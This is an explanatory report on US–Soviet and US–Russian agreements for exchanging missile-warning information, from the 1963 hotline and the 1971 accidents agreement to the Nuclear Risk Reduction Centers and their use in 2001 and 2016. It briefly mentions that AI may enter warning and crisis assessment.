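# US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements and centers for exchanging missile-warning information

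## Why missile warnings can mislead, and what the agreements were for

Since 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents, unexplained signals on their warning systems and planned missile launches. The agreements are meant to keep either government from mistaking a malfunction, an accident or a test for the start of a nuclear attack. They do not limit weapons. The two countries also tried the more ambitious step of having officers from both sides watch warning data together in one room. One such room operated around New Year 2000, but another, planned for Moscow, never opened.

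Missile warnings are less certain than outsiders tend to assume, and governments have very little time in which to check them.

### From launch to decision

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars and command posts used to detect missile launches and judge whether an attack is under way. Satellites detect launches first, using sensors that register infrared light from the missiles' hot exhaust. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are launched from land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) burn their engines only in the first minutes of flight.

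*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how satellite sensors distinguish a missile's exhaust plume from the Earth behind it. Water vapor and carbon dioxide in the exhaust radiate strongly in narrow bands around 2.7 and 4.3 micrometers. The same gases in the cold lower atmosphere absorb sunlight in those bands, so the Earth looks fairly dark to the sensor and the plume stands out. This delays detection, because the atmosphere also hides the missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometers, which takes most ICBMs about a minute. The American satellites of that period scanned the visible face of the Earth every ten seconds, in squares roughly a kilometer wide, and sent down only signals above a preset threshold. Comparing a bright square with the same square ten seconds earlier and later then filters out false signals, because a missile will usually have moved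 into another square, while a glint off a cloud stays in roughly the same place.

Ground radars detect the missile some minutes later, once it rises over their horizon, and track it through the middle of its flight. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists American sites in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland. A radar detects a solid object by its echo and an infrared sensor detects heat, so whatever causes a false alarm in one will probably not cause one in the other at the same time. The United States therefore has a rule, known as dual phenomenology, that an assessment of attack must draw on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", a phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

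Officers then have to decide what the data mean. After a run of false warnings (signals that indicate an attack when there is none), US senators Hart and Goldwater described the procedure in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Four command posts shared the data, including NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. When a signal looked suspicious, duty officers held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one by the time of the report.

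In 1979, duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. They held 69 more of the second kind in the first half of 1980. Over those 18 months, they evaluated a possible attack about twice a week, and four of these cases reached the threat assessment stage.

Better equipment can reduce the number of mistaken reports, but probably not to zero. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, quotes a 2011 document in which US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, treats the rate of mistaken reports as adjustable but concedes that the potential for them "can never be eliminated". If engineers lower the detection threshold, the system reports more glints, but if they raise it, the system may miss a real launch.

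Detecting an attack, assessing it and responding must all happen during the missile's flight. According to a Congressional Research Service brief on the president's authority to launch, a missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide, after subtracting the first minute of climb, the wait for radar data, the conferences and the time launch crews need. Moscow's position was, if anything, worse. Soviet radars alone might give leaders 15 minutes, so the Soviet Union added satellites to extend the warning to perhaps 30. Forden and colleagues estimated in 2000, when Russia's satellites had large gaps in their coverage, that American submarine-launched ballistic missiles from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow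 within 10 minutes of the first radar detection.

Analysts disagree about how dangerous false warnings are. Some argue that a president who can launch before enemy warheads land could also launch on a false warning, and they would remove that option. Others reply that the president can always choose to wait and is unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out Russian attack. This second argument assumes that leaders can tell when a signal is ambiguous, and a message from the other capital is one of the few things that might help them do so in time.

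### Four ways to misread an event

Equipment failure is the best documented cause of false warnings. On November 9, 1979, software put a simulated Soviet attack on NORAD's live displays. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from calling the president when an aide reported that other warning systems showed no launches. On June 3 and 6, 1980, a faulty circuit put the digit 2 in place of zeros in NORAD's routine messages, so command posts saw reports of missiles that no sensor had detected. On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American ICBM launches, probably because high clouds over Montana reflected sunlight into a sensor. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, treated the report as false.

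In the two American cases, the raw sensor data showed that the warnings were false. Officers in June 1980 also noticed that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts, and they concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The June 3 incident still lasted about 30 minutes, the full flight time of an ICBM, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to Carter. Petrov had less evidence because the misleading signal came from the sensor itself, so he reasoned that nobody would start a war with just five missiles.

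A test or a space launch misleads in a different way, because the sensors have correctly detected a rocket. On March 15, 1980, Soviet forces fired four SLBMs from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One of them produced an unusual "threat fan", the projected spread of places it might hit, which led to a threat assessment conference. In October 1979, a radar had picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a report of a launch and an impact. In 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that closely resembled an American SLBM. Careful engineering does not help much in these cases, because the watching side needs to know what the rocket is for, which the launching side knows days in advance.

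In an accidental or unauthorized launch, the missile is real and may carry a live warhead, but no government has decided to attack. Sensors can show how many missiles are in flight and where they are heading, but not whether a government ordered the launch. Petrov's rule of thumb would help somewhat, because a single stray missile does not look like a planned first strike. However, an attack could also begin with a single warhead exploded at high altitude to blind radars to whatever follows.

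Launches by a third state could also mislead. By 1971 Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons too, and the launch point of a missile fired from the ocean does not reveal which country fired it. American satellites identified missiles by comparing their heat with signatures from earlier Soviet launches, which works less well for a type of missile that has not been observed before. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the arms talks that began in 1969, Soviet negotiators wanted common action against third-party attacks and safeguards against unauthorized launches, while the Americans preferred notices of accidents, of interference with warning systems and of missile launches. The 1971 agreement followed the American list more closely and did not promise joint action.

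A misreading can also spread to the other side, because the side that receives a false warning starts to prepare. In November 1979, ten American fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would run a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific Command's flying command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might read such moves as preparation for an attack and set off a chain reaction. An official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents.

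Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people had caught the machines' errors. They seem right about the incidents they examined, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have been more nervous and gone further if the false warnings had coincided with Soviet missile tests or an acute crisis. A rival can reduce part of this danger by announcing when its tests will take place. More generally, in all four kinds of case, the supposed attacker knows that it has not ordered an attack, which is what the other side urgently needs to find out.

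### The hotline and its limits

The first means of asking the other side was the Direct Communications Link, or hotline. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shown that the two leaders badly needed a quick way to reach each other, and on June 20, 1963, American and Soviet representatives signed a memorandum setting up the link. The State Department's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes teletype terminals, which send and print typed text, rather than telephones. A telegraph circuit connected them from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government agreed to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. In 1971 the two sides agreed to add two satellite circuits and more terminals, and they modernized the link again under agreements of 1984 and 1988. Washington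 used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and the line was used again during the 1973 war.

Direct messages between leaders are useful in a crisis that unfolds over days, but they are poorly suited to a missile warning. A leader with under 10 minutes would have to draft a question, send it, and wait while people in the other capital translated it, found their own leader and composed an answer. The two leaders also could not exchange messages about every doubtful signal, because American officers alone were evaluating about two a week.

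The memorandum also did not require either side to send anything. American negotiators had argued in December 1962 that it was neither necessary nor desirable to specify in advance when the link might be used. They wanted it kept for emergencies, and the side conducting a routine missile test would not consider the test an emergency.

Messages between leaders can go wrong even without time pressure, as they did after the false missile warning of November 9, 1979. Five days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter through his ambassador rather than over the hotline. He had very likely learned of the warning from American newspapers. He called it "fraught with a tremendous danger" and was especially bothered by press reports that top American leaders had not known of it at the time. Officials in Washington argued over the reply for almost three weeks. Marshall Shulman, the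 State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the draft they chose was "gratuitously insulting". A fairly junior official sent it to a counselor at the Soviet embassy on December 4. It described Brezhnev's message as "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow called the reply unsatisfactory. A computer fault had led to a quarrel about tone, at least partly because a head of state had complained and the reply had to protect American prestige. A routine technical message, sent the same night by an office responsible for such messages, might have prevented the quarrel.

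### The arrangements since 1971

Most of the later arrangements shift the exchange from leaders to routine notifications, which are messages in an agreed form about specified events. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 named the first such events. In 1987 the two governments agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs), a continuously staffed office in each capital. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* notes that the centers neither replace the hotline nor have a crisis-management role. The launch notification agreement of 1988 covers every ICBM and SLBM launch, and Alberque and colleagues regard it as a model because it has kept working through extreme political tension.

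Forden and colleagues describe a different idea behind the two joint centers, in which officers from each country sit in one room with their own displays and may look over each other's shoulders. The planned center in Moscow is called the Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC).

| Arrangement | What the two sides exchange | When | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Reports of unexplained nuclear incidents, unidentified objects on warning systems and interference with those systems; notice of launches beyond national territory toward the other side | During or right after an incident; before a planned launch | Hotline for urgent messages |
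| NRRC agreement, 1987 | Notifications that other agreements require | Before or after an event, depending on the agreement | Dedicated link between the two centers, at first by facsimile |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Planned date, launch area and impact area of every ICBM and SLBM launch | Before, by at least 24 hours | NRRCs |
| Temporary joint warning center, 1999–2000 | Warning data on missile launches | During, as data arrived | Officers of both countries in one room in Colorado |
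| JDEC, agreed in 2000, never opened | Each side's data on launches it had detected | During or soon after a launch, under the plan | Officers of both countries at one center in Moscow |

AI will probably enter both missile warning and the advice that commanders receive, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) expect in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. The later sections therefore also cover what two states could borrow from these arrangements for AI-driven crisis assessments. These are judgments about an adversary that an AI system produced or shaped and that reach leaders in a crisis.

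## The 1971 duty to report accidents and unexplained warning signals

The Accidents Measures Agreement was a by-product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969 to negotiate limits on long-range missiles and defenses against them. Both delegations were worried about accidental war, so they set up two working groups alongside the main talks. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), one group dealt with the information the two sides would exchange after a nuclear incident, and the other with improvements to the hotline. The governments signed both groups' agreements in Washington on September 30, 1971, about eight months before the talks produced any limits on weapons.

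### What Moscow wanted and what it got

The Soviet proposals went well beyond exchanging information. Gerard Smith (1970), in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*, told President Nixon that the American side would soon present its views on accidental launches and "provocative attack". According to Smith's telegram of April 30, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, had asked for measures against accidental and unauthorized launches, some of them joint, and an agreed course of action if such a launch happened. He also wanted measures to make war less likely if a third country staged a provocative attack, for instance to draw the United States and the Soviet Union into fighting each other. His only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol, which would have restricted forces rather than shared information.

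In July 1970, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the third-party idea was almost a form of alliance against countries that had committed provocative acts (*Memorandum of Conversation*). They were discussing a note that Semenov had handed to Smith at a concert in Vienna. The likeliest target was China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on their common border the year before. Kissinger expected no great trouble over technical means of notification, but he thought the proposed cooperation would significantly change postwar international politics. Dobrynin answered that the delegation in Vienna had written the clause, that he had doubts about it himself, and that Moscow would drop it. But he also said that an agreement on provocative attack was the major political fact for Moscow, so the concession may have been less complete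 than it sounded.

Washington was wary of joint arrangements in general. In May 1970 it had Smith's delegation revise a draft statement to remove any hint of "joint systems" for accidental launches, according to Lambert (1973), *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT*, a paper for the US arms control agency. The statement was a reply to Semenov, who had said that, because of early-warning systems, an enemy might strike missile silos and find them already empty. Smith asked whether he meant that a government should launch its ICBMs on a "possibly fallible reading of signals". Semenov said the remark had nothing to do with accidental launches. Smith then quoted the US secretary of defense, who had called such a policy "very dangerous", and said he would welcome a similar Soviet statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification, and a colleague later said that the Soviets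 considered the question closed. The two governments went on to draft a duty to report doubtful warning signals, but Washington still had no Soviet assurance that Moscow would not launch missiles in response to one.

The signed text left out the joint measures. Each country is responsible for its own weapons, and a third country's missile is covered only as an unidentified object that a warning system might detect. The preamble even says the agreement is "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country". Moscow came a bit closer to its political aim in 1973. According to Russia Matters, the two governments signed a separate agreement that year promising urgent consultations if a nuclear conflict threatened.

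### Article by article

Under Article 1, each side must maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons and improve them "as it deems necessary". Neither has to disclose its safeguards to the other.

Article 2 requires the two sides to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The country that owns the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. This is about all that remains of Semenov's agreed course of action.

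Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately when its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, "if such occurrences could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war".

Article 4 requires advance notice of planned missile launches only if they will go beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other side. This excluded many launches. Soviet ICBM tests that ended on the Kamchatka peninsula never left Soviet territory, and American missiles fired from California to the Marshall Islands were not heading for the Soviet Union. Later agreements widened this duty considerably.

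Article 5 deals with other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each side must act in a way that reduces the chance of the other misinterpreting its actions, and it may send or request information when it thinks this is warranted. Under Article 6, urgent messages go mainly over the hotline and less urgent ones by any channel, including ordinary diplomacy. The remaining articles provide for consultations, amendments, unlimited duration and entry into force on signature. No article covers inspection or the consequences of failing to report. Russia Matters listed the agreement as still in force in January 2020.

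### Who decides that a signal is dangerous

In practice, the country that detects the signal decides whether it "could create a risk". Articles 1 and 5 explicitly give each party discretion, with the phrases "as it deems necessary" and "when in its view", but Article 3 has no such phrase. One could therefore argue that Article 3 sets an objective test, and that a government breaches the agreement if it keeps quiet about a dangerous signal, even if it sincerely thought the signal harmless. This argument seems unlikely to succeed, because nobody outside that government would know enough to make the complaint.

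The condition also leaves a fairly small window for reporting. If duty officers quickly establish that a signal is false, they can say that it never created a risk. If they are convinced it is real, they will believe the other government is attacking and see little urgency in notifying it. The duty applies most clearly while a government takes a signal seriously but still doubts it, which may last only a few minutes.

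A government that reports also reveals information about its warning system. If it tells a rival that its radar has detected an unidentified object, the rival learns what the radar can detect and what its operators cannot recognize. Reporting interference is even more awkward, because the rival may be causing it and would learn that it was working. Admitting that the warning system made a mistake is also embarrassing, and allies and voters may hear about it.

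Neither side can verify that the other is complying. Each side's satellites can detect the other's missile launches and check them against the notices, but a false warning may exist only on displays inside a command post. The rival might notice some of the consequences, such as fighters taking off, but these could have many other causes. If it notices nothing, it cannot tell whether nothing happened or the other side kept quiet. A government could also invent an unidentified object to see what its rival would reveal in reply. That would be reckless given the nuclear forces involved, and nobody is known to have tried it.

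### The code messages of 1976

On September 30, 1976, the two governments signed a protocol in Geneva to speed up the reports required by the 1971 agreement. It replaced full messages over the hotline with the code word ATOM and a number, which stood for a text that both capitals already held. The protocol took effect in March 1977 but was not made public until 2022, when it appeared alongside the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

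| Code | Event | What the receiving side must do |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation | Send information as it thinks necessary |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects | Urgently send the relevant information it has |
| ATOM 333 | Interference with warning systems or their communications | Urgently send the relevant information it has |
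| ATOM 444 | A failed launch of a missile without a nuclear weapon, on a path the other side could misinterpret | Send information as it thinks necessary |
| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident about which the sender wants clarification | Urgently send the relevant information it has |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the other side could misinterpret the sender's actions | Send information as it thinks necessary |

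Article 3 of the 1971 agreement requires only the country that detects an object to report it, although the other country is the one that knows whether it has launched anything. The full text that ATOM 222 stands for ends with a request for urgent clarification, and the side that receives it has to reply. This duty to reply is the important addition for warning signals, and it seems a clear improvement.

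However, there is no code for the most likely reply, that the receiving side has launched nothing, so someone would have to write it out and someone else would have to translate it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977), a message of two or three sentences could go to Moscow within five minutes if the president approved it during an emergency conference, and translating an incoming official message had typically taken about ten. At those speeds, a question and an answer in ordinary text would take about 15 minutes even if Moscow replied instantly, which is roughly the whole flight time of a missile fired from a submarine near the coast. The codes shorten the time needed to send the question but not the time needed to translate the answer.

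The false report of October 3, 1979, apparently the one caused by a falling rocket body, shows how little time a warning might leave. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command center phoned Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, to report a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. Odom called the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, which was too little time to get an answer from Moscow.

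Approval was another obstacle. Every outgoing message needed the president's consent, given directly or through one of three senior officials, and the duty officer had to confirm with the White House that the text was genuine before releasing it. American officers usually resolved false warnings without waking the president. That is good in itself, but it meant the president did not know about the warnings he would have had to approve reporting.

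### The test of November 1979

Neither government is publicly known to have used Article 3. This is only limited evidence that neither did, because leaders tend to keep hotline traffic secret. In 1977 the U.S. Department of Defense noted that former presidents had released information only about the exchanges during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. However, in one well-documented case where Article 3 likely applied, Washington did not send a notification.

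This was the false warning of November 9, 1979, when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. Dobrynin brought Brezhnev's message to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance on November 13 or 14 (American records differ). Brezhnev complained that nobody had told Carter or any other responsible official. He was right about Carter, but Odom had woken Brzezinski. Brezhnev's mistake probably came from the press, since sources had told the *New York Times* that the warning was not urgent enough to pass on to top officials. A notification from Washington would have given him more reliable information.

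It is debatable whether the United States had a duty to report the 1979 false alarm to Moscow. No sensor had detected an object, and "interference" suggests outside meddling, not the Americans' own test software turning up in the wrong place. American officials could also say that no risk of war had arisen. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), sent to brief NATO allies, assured them that all commands had confirmed the data as false in less than six minutes. But the National Security Archive quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director, in which Brzezinski is convinced during those minutes that the United States must hit back, which is strong evidence that there was a risk of nuclear war.

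Officials in Washington do not seem to have considered the 1971 agreement, and the Archive's account of the declassified papers does not mention it. They argued about propaganda. In *Memorandum From the Military Assistant to the President’s Assistant*, Odom told Brzezinski that Brezhnev's message was "not a serious communication" but the start of a campaign, and he wanted a sharp reply to preempt it. NATO was to decide in December whether to put new American nuclear missiles in Europe, and he feared that Moscow would use the incident to frighten the allies. Marshall Shulman at the State Department saw no reason for another protest, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin. The sharp reply went out anyway, partly because Vance had approved that version by accident. In a U.S. Department of State (1979) memorandum, Shulman had asked whether Americans would not also be concerned if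 they learned of a similar Soviet false alert. The 1971 agreement would have been a natural place to look for an answer.

Moscow raised the subject again after the false warnings of June 1980, when Dobrynin asked about them in a meeting with Vance's successor, Edmund Muskie. Muskie said that such signals would not create a "danger of war" because human judgment came between a signal and any response. He was presumably trying to be reassuring, but if he was right, a false warning could never meet the condition in Article 3, and neither side would ever have to report one. Soviet officials may have reasoned similarly about their own false warning of September 1983, which became public only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

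### Agreements on the same model

Three later agreements follow the 1971 text, but none has an equivalent of Article 3, on reporting unidentified objects. Two of them are the Soviet Union's agreements with France, concluded in July 1976, and with Britain, concluded in October 1977. Both commit each side to maintain its own safeguards, to give immediate notice of accidents or unexplained incidents that could lead to a nuclear explosion, and to use a direct line between the capitals. Neither France nor Britain had its own warning satellites, so each had less to report about unidentified objects.

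India and Pakistan signed their version in February 2007, and it runs for five years at a time rather than indefinitely. They had already agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests. The 2007 agreement covers nuclear weapons accidents that could start a war or spread radioactive fallout harmful to both countries. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and publicly acknowledged it only two days later. The agreement arguably did not apply, because the missile carried no warhead. Even so, fallout is probably a better trigger for notification than the risk of war in Article 3 of the 1971 agreement, because a neighbor can measure radiation and will know if the other country failed to report an accident.

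## The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and their permanent message channel

In Washington, every hotline message needed the president's consent, so the hotline was poorly suited to routine technical reports. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up a separate office in each capital, with its own line and standing permission to use it. The American senators who had proposed the idea wanted something much more ambitious.

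### From crisis center to message desk

Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner led a working group on nuclear risk reduction. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023), the group's 1983 interim report called for centers that would watch around the clock for anything that might lead to a nuclear incident. Their staff would have voluntarily exchanged information about actions the other side could misread, kept in touch during a nuclear terrorism incident, and discussed each country's nuclear doctrine and forces. Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, so she is not a neutral judge of the centers. But the paper draws on interviews with the American center's director, Jody Daniel, and includes figures that Daniel supplied.

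The proposal seemed more urgent after the autumn of 1983. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, Petrov received the false warning on September 26, and in November a NATO exercise called Able Archer led Soviet forces to raise their readiness. In 1984 Nunn and Warner sponsored a Senate resolution urging President Reagan to negotiate. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed at their Geneva summit in November 1985 to have experts study the idea. After two informal meetings in 1986, the formal negotiations took only two short rounds, in January and May 1987, and the two governments signed the agreement on September 15.

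The signed version did not provide for discussions of doctrine or give the centers a role in dealing with nuclear terrorism or managing crises. Reagan confirmed that the American center would have no crisis-management role in a February 1988 directive on running it (White House, *National Security Decision Directive*, 1988).

Several American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had narrowed the plan to limit Congress's influence over the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov dispute this, citing CIA reports from the time. According to those reports, American delegates proposed various functions, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegates insisted on sticking to nuclear matters.

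Both accounts could be true. Exercise notices are a modest addition compared with a standing discussion of nuclear doctrine, and the CIA reports, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe them, do not show that Washington ever proposed such a discussion. The administration may have scaled back the plan before the talks, and Moscow may have reduced it further during them.

The loss may also have been smaller than it looks. Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon, two members of the senators' group, wrote in 1986 that most of the centers' work would be technical and would take place before any crisis. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences report also suggested that the centers might be better at avoiding crises than managing them. Still, Blechman called the result "a minimal reduction of a major risk" in the title of a 1988 article.

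### What the agreement requires

The agreement has seven short articles, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) reproduces in full. Each side sets up a center under its own government's control and staffs it as it sees fit. Representatives of the two centers meet at least once a year. The agreement has no end date, and either side can withdraw with 12 months' written notice.

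Two protocols contain the working rules. Under the first, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol I on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), the centers started with only two kinds of message, both about ballistic missile launches. One was the notice required by Article 4 of the 1971 agreement, and the other came from a 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea. The two governments can add more kinds whenever they conclude a new agreement, and they have done so many times.

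The protocol does not mention the reports of unidentified objects that Article 3 of the same agreement requires. Those apparently stayed with the hotline and its ATOM codes. The centers therefore took over the predictable messages but not the most urgent ones. A government could still send a warning report through the centers, because either side may send other messages at its own discretion, "as a display of good will".

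### How one message travels

New START required the United States and Russia to notify each other of many things, including certain flights by heavy bombers.

The treaty requires the United States to notify Russia of a flight that falls under its rules, so no official has to decide whether to tell Moscow. The two sides have also agreed in advance on the notice's content and format. The American center prepares the text and coordinates it with the agencies concerned.

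The center then sends it over a direct, encrypted link. In 1988 this was a fax connection over two satellite circuits, one Western and one Soviet. The machines scrambled each page with random data from floppy disks, which each government supplied to the other through its embassy. In late 1995 the centers moved to encrypted email, according to the blog post *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016). The operators also have their own text link for arranging transmissions. In the original design, a printer recorded everything they typed.

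The United States sends its notices in English, and Russia sends its notices in Russian. This keeps the sender from making mistakes in a foreign language, but the receiver needs time to translate. A fixed format should reduce the delay, because only details such as dates, places and numbers change from one notice to the next. An unscheduled message in ordinary prose would still take longer, as it did on the hotline.

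The receiving center translates the notice and passes it to the agencies that need it. This last step is important. In 1995, Norway told the Russian Foreign Ministry about its research rocket in advance, but the notice never reached the officers watching the radars. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the notice would have reached them through the Russian center, which is part of the Ministry of Defense. That is plausible but can't be tested. The American center is in the State Department, so a Russian notice has to pass to another department before it reaches the military. Reagan's directive partly allowed for this by having the Pentagon supply the center's deputy staff director.

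The American center operates 24 hours a day. According to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), it is staffed by foreign service officers, civil servants and technicians, and its officers translate from five languages. The American and Russian operators test the line every two hours, with a person responding at each end. That comes to almost 4,400 tests a year, probably more than the number of treaty messages the two countries exchange in any year. The tests show that the equipment works and that somebody is at the desk, but not whether a message would quickly reach the right general.

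Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the notices as essentially preauthorized. Political leaders approve the whole category when they conclude the treaty, so nobody has to ask a superior each time. A routine notice also carries less political meaning, because the other side knows it would have received the same notice when relations were better. However, this works only for events that negotiators anticipated.

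### What the message counts show

The American center opened on March 22, 1988, and began formal operations on April 1. It sent its first treaty notice five days later and received the first Soviet one on June 2. By the end of the year the two centers had exchanged 1,800 messages, almost all of them about the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. By its tenth anniversary the American center had sent and received 15,000 notifications under nearly 20 agreements. Some of these were not exchanged with Moscow, because in 1991 the center had also joined a European security organization's message network. New START alone later produced more than 25,000 notifications.

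The table gives Daniel's figures for the American center from 2017 to 2022. The last column combines the figures for three European agreements: the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the Vienna Document on military activities, and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights.

| Year | New START, from Russia | New START, to Russia | Three European agreements, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
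| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 | 3,835 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 | 3,589 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 | 3,946 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 | 2,659 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 | 2,201 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 | 2,496 |

The center also handled a few hundred other messages a year, on subjects such as chemical weapons and nuclear tests. In 2022, New START accounted for a little over 40 percent of all its traffic. Daniel's figures do not separately count notices under the 1988 launch notification agreement, the messages most relevant to missile warning.

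Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that these numbers do not show that the centers reduced the risk of war. The counts mostly reflect how many treaties are in force and how much reporting they require. The pandemic, which halted inspections, probably contributed to the dip in 2020 and 2021. New START traffic rose by more than a fifth in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on a "special duty regime", so higher counts do not necessarily mean that the two countries are safer.

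The absence of nuclear war is also weak evidence of the centers' effect, since there would probably have been no war whether they had reduced the risk a lot or not at all. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how quickly each government translates routine messages and passes them to its agencies. This would at least test how well the centers do their own job. Whether the messages then reduce risk depends on who reads them and how they react, and the best evidence for this is the few occasions when a government sent something unusual.

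### The message of September 11, 2001

After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of military readiness. The State Department's 2012 description wrongly calls it the highest. Russia could have detected some of the preparations and wondered what they were for. The usual link between the two militaries, which ran through the Pentagon, was down after one of the hijacked planes hit the building.

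The deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, therefore had the risk reduction center send Moscow a short message that announced the new alert level and continued, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

No treaty required this message, so it falls under the first protocol's provision for goodwill messages. It was not preauthorized, so Armitage had to decide to send it, but the line, the staff and the distribution list at the other end were ready. Housing the center in the State Department proved useful because the link did not depend on the Pentagon.

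The message's effect is harder to judge. President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President George W. Bush that day, and he offered help, which suggests that Moscow was not inclined to see the alert as a threat. Moscow could also see the burning buildings on television. A government planning an attack could also have sent the same words. The message probably helped most with lower-ranking Russian officers, who would have seen American forces changing their posture and needed an official explanation for their files and their superiors. Sending it took very little effort, so even a small benefit would justify it.

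### The cyber channel of 2013

*Call Me, Maybe* (Arms Control Law, 2013) lists three links that Obama and Putin agreed on in June 2013 for incidents involving computer networks. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software and similar threats. Senior officials would use a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin in a crisis. Formal inquiries about incidents of national concern would go through the risk reduction centers, which were already staffed around the clock.

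The reasoning was similar to that behind the 1971 agreement. The victim of an intrusion into a power grid or a military network may not know whether it came from a government or from criminals in that government's territory. In a joint statement, the presidents authorized the use of the centers' link for urgent messages that could reduce "the risk of misperception, escalation and conflict" (White House, 2013). Unlike with missile launches, however, the two sides did not commit to reporting any particular kind of event. The working group meant to develop this cooperation stopped meeting after the Ukraine crisis began in 2014, as Russia Matters notes, but the link remained available.

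The Obama administration used the channel on October 31, 2016, eight days before the presidential election, to warn Moscow about hacking aimed at American election systems. News accounts disagreed about which line carried the warning, and VOA's *Kremlin*, a Voice of America fact-check, compares several of them. The columnist David Ignatius and the *New York Times* both named the link between the risk reduction centers. NBC News called it the "Red Phone", the popular name for the leaders' hotline. Asked about the "Red Phone", Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, described an ordinary closed line that heads of state use for phone calls. Russia Matters also lists the warning under the 1963 hotline.

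The evidence strongly suggests that the exchange went over the centers' link. NBC Philadelphia, carrying the same NBC report, explains that the "Red Phone" is formally the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center line and sends emails and attachments. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated the Russian campaign, got its record of the exchange from the State Department, which houses the American center, while the hotline terminal is in the Pentagon. The committee calls the line the "cyber hotline" and reports that neither government had used it before. Peskov may have been talking about a different line.

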